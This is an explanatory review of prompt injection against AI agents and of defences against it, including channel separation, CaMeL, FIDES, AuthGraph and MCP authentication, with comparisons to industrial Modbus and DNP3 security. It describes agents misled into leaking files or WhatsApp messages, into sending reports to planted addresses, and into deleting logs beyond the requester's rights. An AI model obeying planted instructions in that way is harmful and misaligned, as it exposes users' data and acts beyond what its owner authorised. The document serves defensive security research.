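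The same thing happened with users' messages. Across four models and 200 conversations, user text labeled as tool output still had an average probability of 76 to 88 percent of being user text. Its probability of being tool output never exceeded 20 percent. In long system messages, later tokens registered less and less as system text, and adding more system labels made no difference. This may be related to the failures that Kariyappa and Suh found in long conversations, though they measured distance from an instruction rather than the length of the system message.

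Ye and colleagues also designed an attack that exploits this confusion. It succeeded about 60 percent of the time against models that had resisted nearly all standard attacks.

Ye and colleagues also tested ordinary prompt injection. In 1,000 trials, an agent summarised a web page that contained a request to send out a private file. The request stayed the same while the text around it varied. Before the model produced any output, the researchers measured how strongly the request registered as user text, and they grouped the trials by that score. The score predicted the attack's success, which rose from 2 percent of trials in the lowest group to 70 percent in the highest.

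Confusion probably explains a good part of the difference, because the relationship held after controlling for the role that the surrounding text claimed for the request. Some of the surrounding text may also have been more persuasive for other reasons. The probes cover only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

### Can more training fix the problem?

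Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist attacks mainly by recognising familiar patterns and do not reliably track who wrote the text. They call this defence "whack-a-mole" because developers have to anticipate each new kind of attack. It also hinders legitimate users, because a model that learns to treat every request to upload a file as suspect will treat its owner's requests the same way.

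The measured gains are hard to explain by memorised patterns alone. After training on IH-Challenge, GPT-5-Mini resisted new kinds of attack, did better on unfamiliar tasks, and stopped most of the people who changed tactics to beat it. The drop from 5.5 to 2.0 percent between two versions of Claude Opus also matters to anyone who uses an agent, whatever change inside the model caused it.

But these results do not show that the models have learned to rely on the label. Training could produce the same gains by teaching a model broader patterns of suspicious text. The automated attacker's steady progress against the trained GPT-5-Mini fits that explanation, although an attacker with enough practice might also find other weaknesses. Probing the same model before and after hierarchy training would help decide between the explanations. If the training had fixed the confusion, the model would begin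 to represent a user-style sentence in a web page as tool output.

Ye and colleagues leave open how training, or an architecture that marks the source of each token, might create a reliable boundary. Until someone demonstrates one, it seems sensible to treat hierarchy training as a way to reduce successful attacks, and to assume when setting an agent's permissions that some will succeed.

### A role label and a sender's address

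A Modbus command has no field for its sender, but a DNP3 message includes a source address. An outstation cannot verify that address without Secure Authentication. A role label seems similar to an unverified address, since it marks where text came from but the model has no key to verify it.

The comparison fails because an intruder on a DNP3 line can put any address in a forged message, whereas whoever writes a web page normally has no control over the role label, which the agent's own software adds when it places the page in the context. Even when the label is accurate, the model may act on the page as if the user had written it. An outstation with the same fault would verify that a message came from a sender other than the control centre and obey it anyway because the wording resembled the control centre's.

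Authentication fixes the DNP3 problem because the outstation's program rejects every message that fails the check. Signing the role label would confirm a label that was already correct and, as with Peh's signed prompts, would not change how the model uses it.

The software can also mislabel text. If a program pastes a supplier's email into the user's message, the email gets the user's authority. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that correct labelling is a security requirement, because models learn to give more weight to text under a privileged label. Hierarchy training makes mislabelling more dangerous, since the better a model follows the hierarchy, the more reliably it will obey instructions in the supplier's email.

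## Can instructions and data be kept in separate channels?

Channel separation carries instructions and data by different routes so that data cannot act as instructions. Researchers have tried to build it into language models and into the software around them. Separate channels inside a model make it less likely to follow instructions in untrusted text, but no design has ruled this out. Ordinary software around the model can guarantee that untrusted text never determines which tools the agent uses. That text may still supply a false address or amount, and the restriction prevents the agent from doing some of the tasks people want it to do.

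### Two inputs for one model

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the application separate inputs for instructions and data. An ordinary program, called the front end, puts a separator made of reserved tokens between them. It also removes anything in the data that could be mistaken for the separator, so an attacker cannot fake the end of the data.

The model still receives instructions and data as one sequence, so it has to learn what the separator means. Chen and colleagues blamed ordinary instruction training for much of the problem, because it teaches models to act on instructions wherever they appear, so they started from base models without that training. Some of their training examples had an extra instruction in the data and a correct answer that didn't follow it.

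Every handwritten attack then succeeded less than 2 percent of the time. An automated attack that tuned its wording to the model still succeeded 58 percent of the time on Llama, down from 97 percent.

*SecAlign* (2024) adds examples of answers the model should avoid. In one sample, the instruction is to write a Python function, and the data describes a test for prime numbers followed by an unrelated question about dinosaurs. Training makes the model prefer an answer that writes the function to one that discusses dinosaurs. A program can build such examples by joining pieces of text, so they don't need to be labeled by hand.

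StruQ and SecAlign both did much worse when attackers adapted to them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which such attacks succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time against StruQ and 88 percent against SecAlign on one benchmark. StruQ's front end guarantees only that the separator is genuine, so the defense depends on training the model to ignore instructions after it.

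### Rotating the data: ASIDE

A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In a standard model, the word "delete" has the same embedding in the owner's request as in a stranger's email. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, gave it two. Their software takes the numbers in the embedding of each data token in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*).

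Rotating the pair (3, 1) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3), which has the same length. The model only has to learn what the rotation means, and ordinary instruction training, with no attacks in it, was enough to teach that.

A probe could then distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly before the model's first layer, and better than in the other models throughout the later layers. Ye and colleagues had found that in ordinary models, a text's style often outweighed its role label.

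The models did not always act on the distinction, even though it had been made easy to read. Across six models, the average success rate of planted instructions fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one test set, but only from 45 to 36 percent on another. The rotation accounts for some of the resistance, since the model obeyed planted text almost twice as often when Zverev and colleagues gave that text ordinary embeddings and changed nothing else. All these tests involved a single exchange, whereas an agent may read dozens of documents in one job.

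### Origin labels that limit attention

Provenance-Aware Transformers, which Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, introduced in September 2026, also change how the model uses the data. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The application labels every token with a ring number: 0 for the system's text, 1 for the model's own, 2 for the user's and other permitted text, and 3 for untrusted text. The attention score from token *i* to token *j* becomes

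score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ).

The first term measures how well the contents of the two tokens match. The second depends only on their rings. At the start of the final stage of training, the second term is −*δ*, a large negative number, when the user's or the model's tokens attend to untrusted ones, and zero for all other pairs. Subtracting *δ* from a score multiplies the untrusted token's weight by *e*^−*δ* before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. If *δ* were 5, that factor would be about 0.7 percent. A stranger can change the first term by choosing different words, but not the second.

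On Llama 3 8B, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.03 percent of the time on three unfamiliar test sets. With the same final training but without the origin components, they succeeded 0.3 to 8.6 percent of the time. Attackers who had full access to the model's weights and optimised against it succeeded 1.44 percent of the time, compared with 50.71 percent for the undefended model. Training alone reduced that rate to 3.19 percent, so the origin components accounted for little of the improvement against this attack.

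Zhang and colleagues call their design an architectural guarantee, which seems too strong because *B* reduces the influence of untrusted text without removing it. Their training examples also make the task easier than it would be in practice. They inserted a hostile sentence into a document and labelled only that sentence as untrusted, leaving the rest in ring 2. An application that receives an email does not know which sentence is hostile, so it would have to put the whole email in ring 3. The model would then largely disregard the text the user wanted it to read. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suppresses legitimate text in ring 3 as strongly as hostile text, and suggest finer labels. They tested usefulness on 805 general requests, which did not measure this loss.

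### CaMeL: planning before reading the mail

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed in April 2023 that an agent use two models, only one of which reads untrusted text. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team published CaMeL, which builds on that idea. Willison explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

Suppose Alice tells her agent to send the quarterly report to the address in Bob's email.

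1. A privileged model reads Alice's request, but none of her mail or files. It writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
mail = find_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_quarantined("Which address does he give?", mail, EmailAddress)
report = open_file("Quarterly report")
send(to=address, attachment=report)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches Bob's email without showing it to the privileged model.
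3. A quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It cannot call tools, and the interpreter accepts only an answer in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with labels. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), these record where a value came from and who may read it. Since the address came from the email, it inherits the email's untrusted label. The report has a label too, which might list Alice and the finance team as its permitted readers.
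5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a policy, a rule written in code, to the labels. The policy might allow the message if the recipient is one of the report's readers, and otherwise ask Alice.

Let *m* again be the owner's message and *d* everything else the agent reads. The plan *π* satisfies

*p*(*π* | *m*, *d*) = *p*(*π* | *m*),

because the model that writes it never receives *d*. A signature on *m* could not achieve this for an agent that reads everything in one context. But the address still depends on *d*.

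### What Bob's email can still change

Suppose Bob's email contains a stranger's instruction to delete Alice's files. The instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot delete anything, and the plan contains no deletion step. The instruction cannot change the message to Bob either. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an injection could not change an email's subject or body, which the plan had already fixed.

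However, the stranger can get the quarantined model to return a false address, which the interpreter accepts because it has the right form. The DeepMind team pointed out this flaw in Willison's original proposal, and he acknowledges it. CaMeL's policy handles the case where the address belongs to someone who is not one of the report's readers.

The policy cannot check whether an address is the one Bob meant. If Bob has a new address, it carries the same untrusted label as a planted one, so the software has to ask Alice about either, and she may not know the answer. If the planted address belongs to someone in the finance team, the policy allows it and the report goes to the wrong colleague. If Alice had asked only for a summary of the email, the stranger could falsify the summary without triggering any rule about sending. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) argues more generally that using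 two models does not by itself protect the values that pass between them.

Someone also has to write the policies. The CaMeL paper lists this among the system's main limitations, along with people tiring of approval requests, the problem South and colleagues raised. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, says he finds such policies hard to think through. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python make it difficult to prove in advance where a program will send its data.

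### Labels on the whole context: FIDES

CaMeL writes its plan before the agent has seen anything. FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each step as it goes, and restricts it according to what it has read. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the context a label that changes whenever a tool result enters it. If either the context or the result is untrusted, the combination is untrusted. The permitted readers become

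readers(combined) = readers(context) ∩ readers(result).

If Alice, Bob and Carol may read the context but only Alice and Bob may read a file added to it, Carol may not read anything the model writes after that. A policy might also forbid sending email to outside addresses once the context is untrusted.

With these rules alone, one email from a stranger could disable the agent for the rest of the job. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only the variable names. If the planning model needs information from the contents, a quarantined model provides it in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

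Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with 629 attack scenarios. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack, but attacks got through when the policy checks were off, so hiding the data was not enough by itself. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more with the reasoning model o1. With the checks off, hiding and revealing data reduced its usefulness by 6.3 percent. These figures are relative to another planner, and the share of all tasks completed may be low. A UCLA team that built a rival system puts it at about 25 percent.

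### Comparing the request with what the agent did

AuthGraph, the UCLA system described in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, May 2026), lets the agent read everything in the usual way but compares its actions with a separate plan. A planner sees only the user's request and the list of tools, and writes a graph of the expected tool calls. The graph specifies which tool's output may supply each important argument. Another model draws a graph of what the agent actually did, and a checker compares the two graphs.

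In their example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel, and a hostile hotel listing contains a flight code. The agent tries to book that flight. Booking a flight is part of the task and the code looks valid, but the graph requires flight codes to come from the flight search. The checker doesn't find the code in the search results, so it blocks the booking.

Wang and colleagues compared AuthGraph with other defences on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of open-ended tasks. One of those defences, Progent, checks each tool call against a set of rules. The agents used GPT-4o, except presumably the one tested with SecAlign, which needs a specially trained model.

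| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDyn | Tasks completed, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% |
| SecAlign | 2% | 76% | 9% | 55% |
| Progent | 2% | 76% | 2% | 7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% |

The task columns are for runs without attacks. CaMeL stopped every attack, but it completed only two thirds as many AgentDojo tasks as the undefended agent and none of the AgentDyn ones. It did better in its designers' own tests, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, where it completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks and an undefended agent completed 84 percent. Those runs used o3, a stronger reasoning model, which may matter a good deal when a model has to write a complete program before seeing any data.

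Time is another cost. CaMeL took about 49 seconds per task in Wang and colleagues' tests, AuthGraph 10 and the undefended agent 5.

AuthGraph completes more tasks partly because it uses models for some of its checks. A model decides whether an unexpected tool call is a reasonable extra step, and often whether a value came from the permitted source. When Wang and colleagues removed the check on unexpected calls, attacks succeeded 21 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. So AuthGraph's most valuable check depends on a model's judgement, which an attacker might be able to influence.

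AuthGraph would not protect Alice from a false address planted in Bob's email, because its rule would require only that the address come from that email. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AuthGraph cannot detect an attacker who corrupts the permitted source itself.

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) replaces written rules with a small trained network. The system labels what the agent has read as trusted or external, and the network chooses between the action the agent proposes and an alternative. On AgentDojo, the software tries both courses of action in copies of the environment, then carries out the one that scores higher. The agent completed 87.6 percent of tasks without attacks and 85.4 percent under attack, and attacks succeeded 0.28 percent of the time.

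These results are not directly comparable with those in the table because the agent used a different model, Gemma 4. PROVISO needs an environment that can be copied and restored, which is easy in a benchmark but harder with a real bank account. The network learns from past outcomes, so it offers no guarantee. Yan and colleagues did not test it against attackers who had adapted to it.

### When attackers adapt

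Against AgentDojo attacks that were fixed in advance, SecAlign does almost as well as the systems that check actions from outside. But Narisetty and colleagues recount that when another team adapted its attacks to twelve published defences, it broke most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time against one of them, MetaSecAlign, a successor to SecAlign. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks was smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), where the strongest attack on each defence, tested on a small Qwen model, succeeded on average 21.7 percent of the time when fixed and 41.8 percent when adaptive.

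There is much less evidence about checks outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues tested one such check, Progent, with an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack adapted to it succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a fixed one, so this one was probably weak. The researchers tried only one adaptive attack, which they wrote by hand, and describe the result as a single small data point.

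*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a much more persistent attacker, which revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations that were supposed to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary code, which examined each response before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That is strong evidence for this kind of check, but the task suited it. A program can search a response for a known secret, but it has no comparable way to recognise the wrong address for Bob.

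### A gateway for the model

A language model cannot reliably separate its owner's instructions from a stranger's, so CaMeL's interpreter or Progent's rules stand between the model and its tools. A gateway that checks message authentication codes for an old controller follows the same principle. Adding the check does not make the model or the controller any better at recognizing illegitimate instructions.

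Agent developers also choose between adding a box and replacing the equipment. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent can run as a proxy in front of an existing agent without changes to it, whereas CaMeL requires a rewritten agent. They judge such checks by a 1970s standard for reference monitors, which are programs that approve or refuse every access. A reference monitor must run every time, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. If the agent can reach a tool without going through the monitor, that path is unprotected, like the exposed cable between a security box and an outstation.

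Label policies also resemble network segmentation, since they restrict which values can reach a tool, as a firewall restricts which machines can reach a controller. Both depend on correctly drawn boundaries. If Alice pastes a stranger's text into her request, the software labels that text as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES also treats unlabelled data as trusted, like a firewall that admits any traffic its rules don't mention. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but it would block more legitimate work.

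A MAC lets a gateway confirm that the control centre chose the exact value in a command. The comparison is limited because a label on Bob's address records only that the address came from an email, not whether anyone with authority chose it.

### Taking the tools away

A plant's one-way link lets data out but not in. An agent can have something like the reverse, where untrusted text comes in but the agent can no longer send anything out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that this works, using the proof checker Isabelle/HOL.

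The proof compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor, but a model that never obeys untrusted text. Let *D*(*X*) be the set of pairs of secret values that an attacker can tell apart by sending text to agent *X* and watching what it does. The real agent is secure in this relative sense if

*D*(agent) ⊆ *D*(reference).

This rule allows disclosures that are part of the agent's task. If Alice wants her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker could get the calendar by making the same request, so an injection that obtains it gives the attacker nothing extra. An injection that also obtains a password reset code breaks the rule.

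Dongol proved that any plan meets this standard if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that whether the model follows an injection does not depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing. Revoking the tools later is not enough, because the model may follow an injection before then.

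Alice's agent could not do its job under this rule, because it has to send the report after reading Bob's email. This loss does not affect whether the agent meets the definition of security, because the reference agent loses the same tool. As Dongol notes, a monitor that refused every call would count as perfectly secure, so designers have to measure separately how many tasks the agent completes.

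Alice could instead approve each message. If she approves the next use of the "send" tool regardless of content, an injection can use up that approval to send private data, and her own message is then refused. Approving the exact message prevents this. An attacker who can measure how long the agent takes to reply may still learn whether a private value is identical to the message she approved, though that leak would hardly matter for most users.

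### Tasks whose steps are in the data

Many useful tasks cannot have a fixed plan, because the agent has to read something before it can know what to do. Costa and colleagues define the difference precisely. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that would complete a task when the agent's data is *d*. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over every *d*.

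Sending the report to Bob meets this condition if the plan can refer to the address by a variable name. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do list" does not, since the list may require a phone call on Monday and a payment on Tuesday. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* notes that the two-model design has no solution when untrusted data specifies the actions. This problem probably explains CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn.

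Separating instructions from data also affects agents that work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an agent that queries a database and reports to an orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work. CaMeL treats the report as untrusted, so an injection in the database cannot redirect the orchestrator. Presumably this also prevents the orchestrator from changing course when the agent finds something useful in the database.

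Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. Its design patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, which the researchers consider a worthwhile trade of usefulness for security. The trade is easy to accept for an agent that only pays invoices, but it would remove most of what people want from a general assistant.

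FIDES compromises by letting small amounts of information reach the planner. If the planner learns only the answers to *n* yes-or-no questions, an attacker who controls every answer can make it take at most 2ⁿ different courses of action. With three questions there are at most eight, and a designer could in principle check them all, whereas free text sets no such limit.

AuthGraph lets the planner extend its plan. For a request such as "check my inbox and reply to urgent emails", the planner marks where it will need to read the mail and lists in advance the tools it may add afterwards. This is probably why AuthGraph completed 51 percent of the AgentDyn tasks, close to the undefended agent's 53 percent. But a stranger can still influence how the agent uses the listed tools, for example by getting it to send a reply that Alice would not have written.

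If Alice tells her agent to do whatever Bob's email asks, Wang and colleagues attribute any harm to her decision to trust the email and leave it outside their system's scope. Separating the channels cannot help her because she has made Bob's text the instruction. She needs proof that Bob wrote the email and a limit on what he may ask for.

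## Do the protocols that connect agents to tools and machines require authentication?

The main protocol for connecting AI agents to tools, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), does not require authentication. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. The March 2025 version added a standard way to authorise clients, but developers can still leave it out. A survey published in May 2026 found that 41 percent of 7,973 public MCP servers had no authentication. Developers have begun to connect agents to industrial controllers through MCP. In one published design, a command can pass from the agent to a Modbus controller without any check on who sent it.

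### Hosts, clients and servers

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes the three parts of an MCP connection. The host is the application that runs the agent, such as a coding assistant. A server is a program that offers tools for tasks such as searching a database or sending an email. A client runs inside the host and exchanges messages with the server.

The client asks the server for a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and the arguments the tool accepts. The host puts this list in the model's context so the model can choose a tool. When the model outputs a tool call, the client sends it to the server, the server carries it out, and the result goes into the context. Whoever runs the server therefore controls the descriptions and the results, and either can contain a prompt injection.

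The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a user's agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation, then later changed it to one that led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without the user's approval. Authentication at the WhatsApp server would not have prevented this, because the request came from the user's own client.

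An MCP server can run on the user's computer, where other machines cannot reach it, or on a remote machine that accepts requests over the internet. Olvera (2025) reports in *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* that Anthropic designed MCP to let its desktop application use local files and simple tools. Modbus had also moved from local use to shared networks.

### Five versions, all with optional authorisation

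*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the Model Context Protocol's authentication rules up to November 2025, and the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists what changed in July 2026.

| Version | Main change to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No requirement for remote servers |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 became the standard method |
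| June 2025 | Servers had to check that a token was meant for them |
| November 2025 | Clients new to a server got a different preferred way to register |
| July 2026 | Clients had to check which login service a response came from, if the response named one |

OAuth 2.1 is a newer version of the login standard that South and colleagues used for delegation. Under the current rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client obtains permission as follows.

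1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and tells the client where to find the login service.
2. The client opens a browser. The user logs in and approves access to that particular server.
3. The login service gives the client a short code, which the client exchanges for an access token. To do this, it must also present a secret it created at the start, so a thief who intercepts the code alone cannot use it.
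4. The client attaches the token to every request. The server checks that the token is valid and meant for it.

A server that follows these rules must refuse invalid or expired tokens and must not pass a client's token on to another service. But the same chapter makes authorisation "OPTIONAL", as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) did the previous November. For developers who support authorisation over the internet, the standard method is recommended ("SHOULD") but not required. Servers on the user's own computer should not use that method and should instead take any credentials they need from their environment, such as the computer's settings.

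There is a reasonable case for making authentication optional, since a public weather service has little need to know who is using it and a login would only get in the way. The MCP project's tutorial strongly recommends authorisation for servers that handle personal data. DNP3 makes a similar distinction, but as a requirement. An outstation with authentication enabled must challenge every write. MCP's closest equivalent is a pair of labels, added in March 2025, that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. They help a client recognise a dangerous tool, but don't require the server to authenticate whoever calls it.

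An access token also proves less than a message authentication code (MAC), because a MAC changes with each command while an MCP token stays the same across requests. Anyone who steals the token can send any request it permits until it expires. MCP relies on TLS to keep the token secret and the messages unaltered.

The July 2026 version also calls for each request to include the client's name. The client fills in this name itself, so it proves the sender's identity no better than the source address in a DNP3 message does.

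### Counting open servers

Several surveys have looked for MCP servers that strangers can reach. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen*, an early one, found 1,862 servers and checked a sample by hand. Censys, which scans the whole internet, published *MCP Servers on the Internet*, and Wiz, which monitors companies' cloud systems, published *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*. Studies by Padilla and by Zhou and colleagues examined servers found through search engines and other public sources.

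| Survey | Date | Servers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 2025 | 119 | All listed their tools without authentication |
| Censys | April 2026 | 12,520 | 91% listed at least one tool to the scanner |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | 41% had no authentication, 29% used a fixed key, 30% used OAuth |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 414 | 92% had no OAuth |
| Wiz | 2026 | Not stated | About 70% listed their tools, and about 42% returned real data |

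These percentages measure different things. A server may let anyone see its list of tools but not run them, which probably explains much of the gap between Wiz's two figures. Padilla's 92 percent counts all servers without OAuth, including those protected by a fixed key. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 70 percent of servers had no OAuth, but only 41 percent were open to everyone.

An open server may also have nothing worth protecting. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who connected could read more than 5,000 records. Censys found 687 services whose tools appeared to control the underlying computer, for example by running commands. It did not try the tools, and some of the servers may have been decoys set up to attract attackers.

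OAuth did not guarantee security either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. Of these servers, 97 percent had flaws in how they let new clients register. The result doesn't extend to all 2,428 OAuth servers in the survey, because the researchers tested only those that let clients register automatically and that outsiders could log in to. They had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may well be better protected.

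MCP servers still compare well with industrial equipment. About 59 percent of the servers in this survey required some kind of credential, whereas the 2021 scan found TLS on only 0.4 percent of hosts using the older industrial protocols. The two surveys measured different protections.

### What the security agencies advise

The NSA published its MCP guidance in May 2026. It concludes that MCP's security is "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees", and lists what the protocol leaves to developers:

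- **Identity and roles.** The protocol does not tie a session to a person, and has no standard way to exchange roles such as "may read" and "may delete".
- **Tokens.** It does not require developers to renew tokens regularly or to be able to cancel them.
- **Approval.** A server that the user has already approved can often gain new abilities without asking again.
- **Logs.** Many servers record little or nothing about who used which tool.

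NSA recommends adding a digital signature, an expiry time and replay protection to sensitive messages. This would give MCP roughly the same protection that DNP3 Secure Authentication gives an outstation. The signature would cover the request itself, as a MAC does and a token does not.

Most of the other measures guard against harm from genuine messages. The NSA advises developers to check every argument against its permitted range, give each tool access only to what it needs, and treat every tool's output as untrusted. In its example, users of a server for GitHub, where programmers store code, gave the server's tools access to all their projects. A misused tool could then copy private code into a public project, and a signature on that request would still have been valid. Organisations should also scan their own networks for unapproved MCP servers, much as CISA wants utilities to find forgotten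 modems.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol came out after the guidance and resolves some of the problems described in the guidance. It removed sessions, so an attacker can no longer take one over, and it ties each client's credentials to the login service that issued them. Its list of changes does not include message signatures or mandatory authorisation.

Six agencies from five countries, including ASD's ACSC, Australia's cybersecurity centre, had issued broader advice on 30 April in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. They also suggest considering whether a simpler solution would work, or whether the task is needed at all.

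In one of their examples, an agent that installs software updates has permission to write to any file. An employee asks it to apply a security patch and also to clear the firewall's logs. The agent does both, although the employee is not in the group allowed to delete logs. This is the confused deputy problem again, and authenticating the agent would not prevent it. In another example, an organisation checks an agent's permissions only when the agent starts, and an attacker later exploits a permission that should no longer apply. The remedy is to check at every call, as a DNP3 outstation does with critical commands.

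### An agent with a Modbus adapter

An agent can reach a controller through an MCP server that translates tool calls into an industrial protocol. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) built and tested such adapters for Modbus, OPC UA and MQTT in *IndustriConnect*. The Modbus adapter has 17 tools, including ones that read and write registers. If an operator asks the agent to set a valve, the model calls the write tool with an address and a value, and the adapter sends the corresponding Modbus command.

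The adapter restricts writes in two main ways. An engineer can turn off all writes with a setting, and the adapter rejects any number that doesn't fit in a register. The second check only prevents errors. It rejects 70,000, which is too large, but accepts any dangerous value that fits, as a Modbus device does.

The switch is more useful because a misled agent cannot change anything through the adapter while writes are off, and an agent that only monitors equipment does not need them. But once an engineer turns writes on, they are on for every user. Xavier and colleagues call these restrictions "configuration controls, not authentication".

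The evaluation had 870 trials with 2,820 tool calls. In all 30 trials with writes switched off, the adapter refused the write. The trials used simulated devices on one computer, and a fixed script made the tool calls in place of a language model. They therefore show that the adapters work as designed but do not test whether an agent would choose the right command or resist a prompt injection.

With Modbus, neither the agent's connection to the adapter nor the adapter's connection to the controller authenticates the sender. The adapters ran as local MCP servers, which should not use MCP's authorisation method, and the controller accepts ordinary Modbus commands. Xavier and colleagues warn that a prompt injection could trigger an unintended write, and that the adapters keep no secure log that would help explain it. For real plants, they recommend permissions for each user and tool, a log of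 every write, certificates at both ends of the connection to the equipment, and human approval for safety-critical changes. Many old controllers would need a gateway to use certificates.

Controls engineer Tobey Strauch is more optimistic in Control Design's *What is model context protocol?*. Strauch expects MCP to add 10 to 100 milliseconds of delay, which is acceptable because the controller's fast loop does not wait for the agent. The controller can also check each value before using it. Strauch writes that an agent cannot bypass the MCP layer to reach the machine. That is true only if the agent has no other route to the plant's network, and a tool for running commands might provide one.

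Official guidance on this combination was already available. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries published on 3 December, covers AI in general, not just agents. The risks it names include AI models of a plant that become less accurate over time and AI systems that bypass safety procedures. According to a summary by NCSC-NZ, New Zealand's cybersecurity centre, the agencies want operators to test AI models continuously, oversee what the systems do and include them in incident response plans. These measures would help an operator notice a misled agent, whose commands would still pass authentication because its identity is genuine.

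### A gateway that checks the agent's signature

Sharif of CyberSecAI, whose claim about past attacks was too broad, proposes placing a gateway between agents and old controllers. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a work in progress that the internet standards body has not endorsed. The current version is dated 26 August 2026 and expires on 27 February 2027.

In the draft's main example, an agent detects that a boiler's pressure is too high and lowers the burner's set point from 850 to 780 degrees.

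1. The agent signs the command with its private key. It attaches a passport, a record signed by the plant's certificate authority that contains the agent's public key, trust level and permitted actions.
2. The gateway verifies both signatures and checks that the passport has not expired and that nobody has revoked it.
3. It rejects a command that it has already seen or whose timestamp is more than 30 seconds out.
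4. It checks that the agent's trust level and permitted actions cover this command, and that the new value is within a safe range.
5. It sends an ordinary Modbus command to the controller, signs the controller's reply for the agent and records the exchange.

The draft estimates that the checks take 1.87 milliseconds and sets a limit of 5. That is fast enough for a boiler but too slow for the most urgent substation messages. The draft's rules require trust level 2 to write a single register, but its example requires level 3 for the same command.

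If the gateway fails, it must block all traffic, and operators of safety-critical equipment need a bypass activated with a physical key. The bypass addresses operators' common fear that security equipment will stop a genuine command in an emergency. Sharif also suggests introducing the gateway in stages, first recording unsigned commands, then giving warnings, and finally blocking them. CISA gave operators similar advice about signing.

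### When the agent has been misled

Suppose the boiler agent has a genuine key and passport, but a false entry in a maintenance log leads it to conclude that the pressure sensor is faulty, and it decides to raise the burner to 900 degrees.

| Gateway check | Command from an unknown machine | Command from the misled agent |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and passport | Blocked | Allowed |
| Repeated or old command | Blocked if copied from an earlier one | Allowed |
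| Trust level and permitted actions | Blocked | Allowed, because changing set points is its job |
| Permitted zones | Blocked | Blocked only for equipment outside its zones |
| Number of writes per minute | Blocked | Allowed up to the limit |
| Safe range | Blocked | Blocked only if 900 is outside the range |

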